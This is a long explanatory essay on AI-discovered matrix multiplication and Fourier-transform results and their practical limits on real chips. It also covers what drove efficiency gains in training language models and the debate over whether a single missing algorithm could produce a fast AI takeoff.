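1. Suppose someone wants to multiply the same polynomial A by P, by Q and by R. It is enough to multiply A by two mixtures, P − zQ and Q − zR. Adding z times the second result to the first cancels Q and leaves AP − z²AR. If AP is short enough, it fills the low positions and AR the high ones, so both are readable. AQ then follows by subtraction. Two multiplications have delivered three products.

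2. This alone saves nothing, because the mixtures are longer than P, Q and R. But a longer chain of mixtures leaves a gap of zeros between the two end products, and part of one more product fits into the gap. A symbol ε, which stands for a vanishingly small number, keeps this extra product from disturbing the others. With c multiplications one now gets c + 2 products, while the inputs grow in length by a factor of only about 1 + 3/c.

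3. Repeating the trick with further variables (x, y and so on) multiplies the gain each time.

4. All these products still share the factor A. Pass removes this restriction by interpolation, at a cost of less than a factor of two.

5. Applying the method to the rows, the columns and the dimension that the two matrices share turns the saving on polynomials into a saving on matrices. After enough rounds, the result is a fixed recipe for v-by-v matrices, which a program can apply to blocks just as it applies Strassen's.

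The method reaches every exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 3 this is 2.69, already better than Strassen's exponent. For c = 10 it is 2.37, just below the record that stood until September, and for c = 100 it is 2.26. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2 and the expression approaches 9/4.

Several other groups re-proved the bound and extended it. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proves it for every number system that allows division, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) describes a version that uses only whole-number coefficients.

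*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) also covers non-square matrices. Multiplying a 10,000-by-100 matrix by a 100-by-10,000 matrix takes 10 billion multiplications by the schoolbook method. For matrices with these proportions, the number of steps now grows barely faster than the number of entries in the answer (100 million in this example). Language models multiply matrices of about this shape when they compare every word in a long text with every other, so a practical version would be valuable to AI developers.

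### Proof that 9/4 is the limit

Amanov and colleagues showed that the ingredients of the October proof can't give an exponent below 9/4. On November 24 OpenAI proved that no other method can give one either.

Maier outlines the argument. If an algorithm had an exponent of, say, 2.24, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network, built from small components, that checks whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually be smaller than another theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists. OpenAI formalized the result in the proof checker Lean, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that two separate checking programs accepted a fresh build of the formal proof.

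The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that this proof shocked him more than the value of the exponent. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that multiplying n×n matrices takes at least some constant times n² multiplications, which is compatible with an exponent of 2. He had never expected proving a higher exponent to be much easier than settling whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms.

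The theorem also shows that, at every size n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. The theorem rules out an exponent of 2, but at this size it still leaves room for a 2,000-fold reduction, which could be a very large practical improvement.

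### What the new exponent is worth at real sizes

A constant factor above 1,000 would cancel the 1,000-fold saving at 10,000 rows. More generally, a constant factor of C cancels the gain for matrices with fewer than C^(4/3) rows. With a constant of a million, the break-even point is 100 million rows, and a matrix of that size would take up 20 petabytes at two bytes per number.

Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" and its constants "enormous". He gives no break-even size, but the inequalities in his proof allow an estimate. Even with c = 4, the most favorable choice for a small recipe, they guarantee fewer than v³ multiplications only for matrices with more than 10^112 rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Strassen's recipe, by comparison, is for matrices with two rows.

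Pass wanted a short and simple proof, so optimizing for size would surely yield much smaller recipes with a useful exponent. No one knows how much smaller, and the recipe would have to shrink by about a hundred orders of magnitude before anyone could run it.

### Memory, precision and chips

Even a recipe of modest size is limited by the time chips need to move numbers between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic, which operation counts leave out. A chip roughly like the data-center chips of the mid-2020s performs 10^15 operations a second and moves 3 × 10^12 bytes a second. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 2 × 10^12 additions and multiplications, or 2 milliseconds at full speed. Reading both matrices and writing the result, at two bytes per number, takes 0.2 milliseconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the multiplication would be only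 about ten times faster.

Strassen's method moves more data than this. Suppose a program applies it once to these matrices, using 18 separate additions and seven multiplications of blocks with 5,000 rows. Each addition reads two blocks and writes one, moving 150 megabytes. The 18 additions take 0.9 milliseconds in total, while avoiding an eighth multiplication saves only 0.25 milliseconds. On this chip the method would break even at about 36,000 rows, although it needs fewer operations than the standard method from 16 rows up. A skilled programmer can lower the break-even size by combining the additions with the multiplications, so that fewer intermediate blocks travel to memory and back.

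The design of AI chips also favors the schoolbook method. The chips contain special units that multiply small blocks and add up the results, while separate additions run on general-purpose circuits that are many times slower. Strassen's method, which replaces one multiplication with many additions, suited the computers of 1969 much better. A manufacturer could design a chip around a different method, but that would take years and be worthwhile only if the method were clearly better.

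Numerical precision is another problem. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and that a = 1, b = 0, f = 0.001 and h = 1,000. The schoolbook method correctly finds af + bh = 0.001. Strassen's method first calculates f − h, which is −999.999, and the computer rounds this to −1,000. M3 is then −1,000, M5 is 1,000, and their sum is 0 instead of 0.001. The error is tiny compared with the largest numbers involved, but it erases the small entry completely. AI developers often train with 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant digits, which leaves little room for further loss of precision.

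Recipes that use ε are even more sensitive to rounding errors. If a program replaces ε with a small number such as 0.001, it later has to divide by that number, which makes the errors a thousand times larger. Pass avoids this by removing ε and working with exact whole numbers, but the resulting recipe is larger.

### Integer multiplication and the Fourier transform

The other famous results of the autumn show a similar gap between theory and use. Fast methods for multiplying very long integers rely on the Fourier transform, so a faster transform gives faster multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, a program treats each number's digits as a short signal, transforms both signals, multiplies the results point by point and transforms back. This gives the sums of digit products 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying the tens turns them into 7,006,652.

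vitalik.eth.limo explains the new idea in OpenAI's integer algorithm. It arranges the numbers in a grid with many dimensions and carries out steps along several dimensions at once. It then processes huge batches of these combined steps together, which saves a small share of the work. The saving requires many dimensions and enormous batches, so the method has no use at ordinary sizes.

The first version lowered the power of log n from 1 to 1 − 2^−182. For numbers with a billion binary digits, this saves less than one part in 10^54. Harvey, who helped find the previous best algorithm, still considers the improvement enormous. All progress between 1971 and 2021 had removed only a factor of log log n, and any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually outgrows that. But log log n is about 5 at a billion binary digits, so removing that factor, though a smaller improvement in theory, saves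 far more than the new result at any size people will ever use.

For the Fourier transform, OpenAI's October algorithm also reduced the number of operations by a factor of only a tiny power of log n. A much stronger result on November 24 showed that about n times the square root of log n operations are enough, and that no method can do better in the linear-circuit model, where each operation forms a weighted sum of two values.

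At n = 2^20, or about a million measurements, log₂ n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Ignoring constant factors, the number of operations falls from 21 million to 4.7 million, a gain of about 4.5-fold. At the same size, replacing the direct method with the fast Fourier transform reduces operations by a factor of more than 50,000. The new gain grows slowly with n and reaches tenfold only at 2^100 measurements.

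It is doubtful whether even the 4.5-fold gain is achievable. Maier points out that the linear-circuit model allows constants that are huge or numerically delicate and does not count memory access, which dominates the running time of real programs. The manuscript gives no explicit constants for the new method.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Two earlier AI systems from Google DeepMind looked for algorithms small enough to write down. AlphaTensor, from 2022, treated the search as a game in which each move is a multiplication and the goal is to finish in the fewest moves. For 4-by-4 matrices, applying Strassen's formulas twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to use 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Lifeboat's *DeepMind breaks 50-year math record using AI* reports that two researchers in Linz improved on the new records by one step within a week. They reduced AlphaTensor's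 count for 5-by-5 matrices from 96 to 95.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and revise programs, found a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 in 1970, but his method swaps the order of factors, so it doesn't work when the entries are themselves matrices. Applied recursively, AlphaEvolve's method has an exponent of 2.792 and uses about 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's algorithm on matrices with 10,000 rows. This gain is small, and the method also requires more additions.

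AlphaEvolve's most useful result for AI training sped up matrix multiplication without changing the number of multiplications. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fast memory, so programs cut them into tiles and process one tile at a time. AlphaEvolve found better rules for choosing the tiles in a matrix multiplication routine, or "kernel", that Google uses to train its Gemini models. DeepMind reported that this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

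These two figures are consistent if the kernel took a small share f of the training time. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 of its former time, which saves 18.7% of it:

f × 0.187 = 0.01, so f is about 5%

If DeepMind instead meant that the kernel takes 23% less time, f is about 4%. Either way, Amdahl's law implies that reducing the kernel's time to zero would have made training only about 5% faster. The calculation covers only the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved, and matrix multiplication as a whole probably takes a much larger share of training time.

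DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve cut the tuning of such kernels from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This speedup may matter more than the 1%, since engineers must retune kernels for each new chip and model.

### What the results imply for a fast takeoff

Part of the commenter's scenario has now happened. Experts had studied a sub-problem for more than fifty years when AI found a much better growth rate for it within weeks, with almost all of the improvement coming at once. Nobody extrapolating the trend since 1987 would have expected this. It is now harder to argue that decades of slow progress on a problem rule out a sudden jump, at least for precisely stated problems whose solutions a computer can check.

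The jump failed at a different point in the scenario, because there is no gain at the matrix sizes AI developers use. But this is weaker evidence for a gradual takeoff than it may seem, because the exponent had never been the bottleneck in training. The algorithms with exponents near 2.37 were already useless in practice, and developers were using the schoolbook method on chips built for it. Developers are limited by how fast a particular chip can multiply matrices with a few thousand or tens of thousands of rows, and AI's record on that problem is AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup.

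A larger practical speedup might still be possible. The lower bound permits up to 2n^(3/4) times fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method, or about 360 times fewer at 1,000 rows. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can achieve even a tenth of this and also suit the memory and precision of real chips. Mathematicians have mostly tried to lower the exponent, and OpenAI gave its model open research questions, so an AI that searched with equal skill for low running times would be working on a much less studied problem. But chip designers and programmers have strong financial reasons to look for faster methods, and they have also searched for decades.

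AI-found lower bounds could rule out other jumps, as the November proof did for an exponent of 2. Aaronson expects that a proof that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm "is not far", and such a proof would rule out the largest jump anyone has imagined. If AI keeps proving limits as quickly as it finds algorithms, researchers will have a clearer idea of which problems could still have undiscovered faster algorithms.

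Those limits apply only to the problem that each theorem describes. The bound of 9/4 holds for methods that multiply any two matrices exactly, but training tolerates approximate answers, and its matrices may have structure that a program can exploit. Developers can also change the training method so that a model reaches the same ability with fewer or smaller matrix multiplications, and the exponent does not limit how much computation this could save.

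## Where the efficiency gains in training language models came from

Developers need far less computation to train a language model to a given standard than they did ten years ago. Matrix multiplication takes only slightly less computation in practice, and the gain came from changes to the models' design, the training methods and the training text. If a few discoveries produced most of the gain, AI has already advanced in large jumps, and another would be less surprising.

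The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used results from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, and extrapolated this to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, though later papers usually give the starting year as 2012. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is wide, from about 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 5 months would give a gain of about 17 million-fold, while halving every 14 months would give about 380-fold.

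Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain by fitting a formula in which efficiency grows steadily with the calendar year, so the total could consist of a few big discoveries or thousands of small ones. They never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They estimated that one discovery, the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), improved efficiency 7.2-fold, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

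### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. They then replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how many times more computation the model needed to reach the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain.

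Most of the gains were small. A newer way of encoding the position of each word made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) made it 1.17 times as efficient. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers within a reasonable range.

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four components predicted a total gain of 3.55-fold, but a model with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much computation as the modern one (or 2.7 times, by another way of comparing the runs). Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates how much each contributed.

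At this small scale, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the kind of network that language models used before 2017. Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments did not cover, including better data, raises the total efficiency gain to 76-fold. A factor of about 290 remains unexplained.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows with scale

The older network, called an LSTM (long short-term memory), reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, so it cannot process a word until it has finished the one before. A Transformer compares all the words with each other at once, which lets many processors share the work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, while an LSTM's steps grow only in proportion to it. The Transformer is therefore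 less efficient by the measure that algorithm textbooks use.

Its advantage lies in how much it learns from additional computation. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted this formula:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for an early Transformer. With these exponents, halving the avoidable loss takes about 31,000 times as much computation for the LSTM (2 to the power 1/0.067) and about 2,400 times as much for the Transformer.

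Setting the two fitted curves equal gives the compute-equivalent gain as a function of computation rather than a single number. With the published coefficients, A = 39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for the early Transformer, the result is roughly:

gain = 0.000077 × C^0.328

| Operations used to train the Transformer | How many times more the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 280 |
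| 10^22 | 1,300 |

The Transformer's advantage is scale-dependent: it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. The experiments reach about the scale of the first row, and the other rows are extrapolations.

If these fits are right, reducing the avoidable loss by a factor of k takes about k^15 times more computation with an LSTM and about k^11 times more with an early Transformer. That makes the Transformer surprisingly close to what the commenter in Christiano's discussion had in mind, since researchers had been using a method with a worse growth rate until someone found a better one.

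The gain at the time was probably a little below the 100-fold speedup that the commenter's strong test requires. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77-fold for 2017 training runs, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20- to 50-fold from the original translation experiments. In English-to-German translation, for example, the best earlier system took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train, while a basic Transformer performed slightly better after 3.3 × 10^18.

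### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with ten times more computing power can train a larger model, train on more text, or do some of each. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that implies making the model about 5.4 times as large and using only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow by about 3.2 times, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

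The gain from correcting the earlier mistake also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula by which switching from the old rule to the new one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 for a run with 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. This assumes that developers followed the old rule, which is unclear for many models.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake did not matter much until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

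### How two changes make up 88% of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all the improvements to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide them is by doublings. A 352-fold gain is about 8.5 doublings, and the total gain of 3,360-fold is about 11.7.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Doublings | Share of the total |
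|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under the old scaling rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other measured improvements | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 1,300, which is the Transformer's advantage when developers also divide their computing power well. The total for the whole table is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, other innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

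Drawing on his work with Sanderson and colleagues, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He calls an advance compute-dependent if its benefits appear mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent if they appear at every size. Three compute-independent advances together gave a 3.5-fold gain on a 165-million-parameter model, while the largest compute-dependent advances gave gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. He guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

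That guess is rough because the team classified many advances from the literature without testing them at several model sizes. The category also covers more than improvements to the learning curve. Multi-query attention, for instance, reduces the memory a model uses, which is very useful for a large model but helps little with a small one that already fits on its chip.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

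Suppose every developer had switched to the Transformer in 2017 and nobody had invented anything since. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so by the formula above, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown by a factor of 4.1^0.328, or about 1.6, each year. A researcher would then find algorithmic progress of 60% a year if they compared each new model with an LSTM, but none if they compared it with the 2017 Transformer.

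Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same contrast when they extrapolated for a series of modern Transformers, with efficiency gains of 63% a year against an LSTM and 0% against a standard Transformer. Ho and colleagues had warned that their estimate ignored this effect. Time and computing power increased together in their data, and their formula attributed the growing advantage to time.

The smooth curve is therefore poor evidence that language models improved through a steady stream of discoveries. But a big discovery can have gradual effects. Most of the Transformer's present advantage arrived only as developers built larger data centers in the years after its introduction.

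Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a scale-dependent algorithm has a larger immediate effect if people discover it later. According to the fitted curves, discovering the Transformer in 2023 would have brought an immediate gain of about 1,300-fold, compared with 77-fold in 2017. The fast-takeoff scenario depends on a late jump of this kind.

But the same property makes a late discovery less likely. Forethought argues that with a 2026 computing budget, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times better than an LSTM, so researchers could hardly overlook it. An algorithm of this kind becomes easier to find as computing power grows, but that would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

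### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020. The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who helped lead the 2024 study, calls an earlier version of the extrapolation heroic. He finds the case for scale dependence plausible but does not want to rely too much on one paper.

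Extrapolating that far makes the total sensitive to small changes in the slopes. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, lowers the total from 3,360 to 485, and making it 25% larger raises the total to 35,860. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still account for most of the total in both cases.

The published estimate of the total efficiency gain has changed a lot. Forethought quotes a 21,400-fold gain from an early version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which extrapolated to larger budgets, while the conference abstract gives a 6,930-fold gain. The share due to scale-dependent changes stayed at about 90%, so the claim that progress was concentrated is much more robust than any estimate of its size.

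The comparison probably also overstates how much efficiency would be lost without the Transformer, because of the LSTM it used. Gundlach and colleagues chose a network with a single layer, which did better in their tests than one with two. But they found very little earlier research on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas thousands of people have spent years tuning Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. They also left out LSTM variants from after 2017, which researchers would surely have worked harder on without the Transformer.

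Another problem has the opposite effect. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word, so it can have far more parameters without needing much more computation. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain rises with computation. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20. These estimates disagree, but replacing the twofold gain with the sevenfold one would raise the total to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share to 97%.

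### Many small multipliers or a few large ones

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers". He said that many improve efficiency about 1.2-fold, some about twofold, and a very few about tenfold. He guessed that together they improved efficiency about fourfold a year.

One tenfold gain equals about 13 small gains multiplied together. But eight small gains are enough for a fourfold gain if they multiply fully, so a company could improve this fast without any large discovery. The experiments on overlapping components give some reason to doubt that small gains do multiply fully. However, Amodei knows of improvements that his company has never published, which no outside study can include.

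Byrnes finds the fourfold annual rate hard to believe as a long-run average. Over seven years it would compound to about 16,000-fold, all of it after the switch to the Transformer. He divides progress into five kinds.

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The Transformer and Chinchilla, then probably less than 10-fold since 2018 |
| Methods that make long texts practical | Probably very important, but hard to quantify |
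| Optimization for particular hardware | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Better training data | Important, but hard to quantify |
| New training aims, such as step-by-step reasoning | Not measurable as efficiency |

He suspects that Amodei counts some hardware-specific work twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, they have improved the software by a factor of 1.5. An outsider who multiplies this factor by the growth in chips will overstate the company's progress, because each chip does only as much useful work as it did before the expansion.

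Byrnes, who stresses that he has never trained a language model, checked his account against nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He divides the roughly 600-fold saving like this:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithms) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (data)

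This shows only that his account can fit the facts, since he chose the factors to give the right product. The hardware factor may be too low, since Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) that computation became about 11 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024. With that figure, the other three factors would multiply to about 55 instead of 100. In either case, no single kind of progress dominates once the Transformer is in place.

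Byrnes concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best they can do with a given approach. He also forecasts a sudden takeoff from a different kind of AI.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest shows the small improvements in more detail. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. METR (2026) analyzed 77 successive records from May 2024 to March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average new record was less than 5% faster than the one before.

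METR, with help from an AI model, rated how original each contribution was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library, produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. Ideas that contestants invented contributed only 1.6-fold, although one of these was Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters that developers later used in much larger models. The rest came from importing or adapting published work, so the contest's two years of gains drew partly on years of earlier research.

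The gains look just as spread out across individual changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that saved between half a second and four seconds each, about 28 seconds altogether. More recently, even large efforts have brought small gains. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents carried out about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest scored by training steps and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. In July METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor.

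Winning the speedrun takes many small improvements, which is compatible with the finding that two changes account for 88% of the gain. The contest fixes the size of the model, the data and the target, so contestants can't benefit from an idea that works only at larger scale. Even an advance as important as the Transformer might not win if its advantage appeared only in larger models. Gundlach found no speedrun improvement that clearly becomes more valuable with scale. He estimates progress for models of this size at about 1.6-fold a year since 2019.

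### How much came from better data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that remains after accounting for computing power, because most of it came from better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now select text carefully, pay experts to write more, and have strong models produce examples for weaker ones.

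Ho now shares part of this view. His current best guess is that overall software progress is tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier. He does not think the two models' designs differ nearly enough to explain that, and considers better data and scale dependence the two likely reasons.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) tested the question directly by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections, one of each from successive years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newest text gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Here too, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total. The product is 44-fold, but moving from the oldest pair to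 the newest improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

The Transformer could still have played a dominant role despite this result, because the oldest recipe tested was already a Transformer. The experiment also gave every recipe a good balance of model size and training text, which removes the effect of the Chinchilla correction. The result covers only the period after the switch to the Transformer, when data seems to have mattered more than the recipe, at least for small models.

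Large models may benefit less from filtering out bad text. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity to waste on such text, while a large one can absorb almost everything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but became harmful with enough computation. Patel and Han also think the main value of better training recipes was to make huge training runs possible, which their measure doesn't capture.

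Gundlach objects that some of the apparent gain from data comes from using data better. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and could have done much better with a larger collection of similar quality. Gundlach estimates the gain from quality alone at about two- to fourfold.

If data is the main source of recent gains, a missing algorithm is less likely to be holding language models back. Progress would then depend on finding or producing good text, since selecting from a fixed collection has limited benefit.

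### Reasoning training

The most important recent change, which none of these measurements cover, came in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason step by step. A model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI lists an estimate that this improved early reasoning models' results on science and mathematics tests as much as about ten times more training computation would have. A gain of that size is one of the rare large multipliers on Amodei's scale.

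SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its models improved only through this later stage of training. Forethought thinks the method probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

The gain probably depends on scale, because the model has to succeed occasionally before training can reinforce anything. In 10,000 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in a million tries has only a 1% chance of succeeding at all, while one that solves it once in ten tries succeeds about a thousand times. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning started to work partly because base models had become good enough to succeed occasionally. Nobody has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training changes with the amount of computation.

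Unlike the Transformer, this episode had one feature of a fast jump, a small hardware overhang. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that companies were spending so little on the new stage that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Developers could therefore scale it up many times over on chips they already had. Even so, OpenAI's improvements came in a series of models over a year and a half.

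## The dispute over a missing algorithm for general intelligence

The Transformer and reasoning training both improved AI enormously, but took years to have their full effect. Some researchers expect a future discovery to act much faster. They think AI still lacks one central method, and that a system with it would quickly go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability. Measurements of past language models can't settle the dispute, because the new method would replace those models. Both sides therefore also argue from human evolution, the history of invention and what is known about the brain.

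### Reasons to expect one decisive discovery

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a scenario in which developers have fast computers, plenty of data and most of the components of a general intelligence, but lack one key insight for years. Once someone has that insight, AI could jump from below human level to far above it, because everything else is already in place.

He also described how smooth progress in an AI's components could produce a jump in its overall performance. Suppose an AI can tackle problems with specialized tools or with general reasoning, and uses whichever works better. The tools start at 50 points and gain one point a year. General reasoning starts at 10 and doubles every year. The AI's overall score rises by one point in each of the first two years, by 28 in the third, when general reasoning overtakes the tools, and by 80 in the fourth.

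Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies heavily on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, humans have about four times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which have about four times as many as rhesus monkeys. The increase from monkeys to chimpanzees had fairly modest results, while the increase from chimpanzees to humans led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that natural selection had shaped human brains for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains could later design nuclear power plants. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so on this argument a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have made it capable of a huge range of new tasks, and AI developers might come across a similar change.

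Yudkowsky also points to inventions that were of little use until the last crucial piece was in place. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons releases the next. A thousand neutrons die out almost completely within 10,000 generations if each releases 0.999 new ones on average, but grow to about 22 million if each releases 1.001. An hour before the first self-sustaining chain reaction, physicists had a reactor that was almost good enough but could not sustain one. Similarly, nobody launched a digital currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He accepts that inventions have precursors, but denies that a precursor with most of the ideas must have even a tenth of the effect.

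Byrnes (2025), who studies brain-like AI, makes a more detailed case in *Foom & Doom 1*. He describes the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as about 100 million similar units that together form one general learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, and people have used the same design to learn farming, physics and how to run companies. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

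Byrnes guesses that an AI based on the same principles could learn everything it needs on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10^22. A reader who replied to him estimated the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. That is 15 times Byrnes's figure but less than a sixtieth of GPT-4's. Such estimates are very uncertain, because nobody knows which of the brain's activities an AI would have to reproduce.

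Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come before the new kind of AI does anything impressive. He thinks superintelligence would then take between zero and 30 person-years of research and arrive within about two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts millions of person-years of research between the same two points. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to a skilled human's level takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes little more. Developers could also give a humanlike AI more simulated neurons, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn.

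The takeoff he describes does not depend on recursive self-improvement. In terms of Bostrom's relation, recalcitrance would already be so low that ordinary researchers could complete the takeoff on their own. AI systems that did AI research would only shorten a takeoff that was already short.

### Reasons to expect cruder versions first

Christiano disagrees, arguing that a worse version of something is easier to build and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be almost as useful. He reasons that if a company could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less capable one that would still transform the world. Someone would have tried, because the profits would have been enormous. He conceded in 2018 that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to this pattern.

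He also called the analogy to humans and chimpanzees the best argument against him. His answer is that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability, and a chimpanzee slightly better at abstract thought may have gained little from it. An easy improvement could therefore remain unused for millions of years. AI developers, who are looking for useful abilities, would notice it much sooner. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. Sales jump when the company finally hires salespeople, but only because its managers had neglected something obvious.

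Yudkowsky replied that evolution's aims do not affect what kinds of minds are possible, and that humans prove a small change to a limited mind can make it far more general. This is a good argument that such changes exist. But a fast takeoff also requires developers to find one late, and Christiano's answer gives a reason to expect them to find it early.

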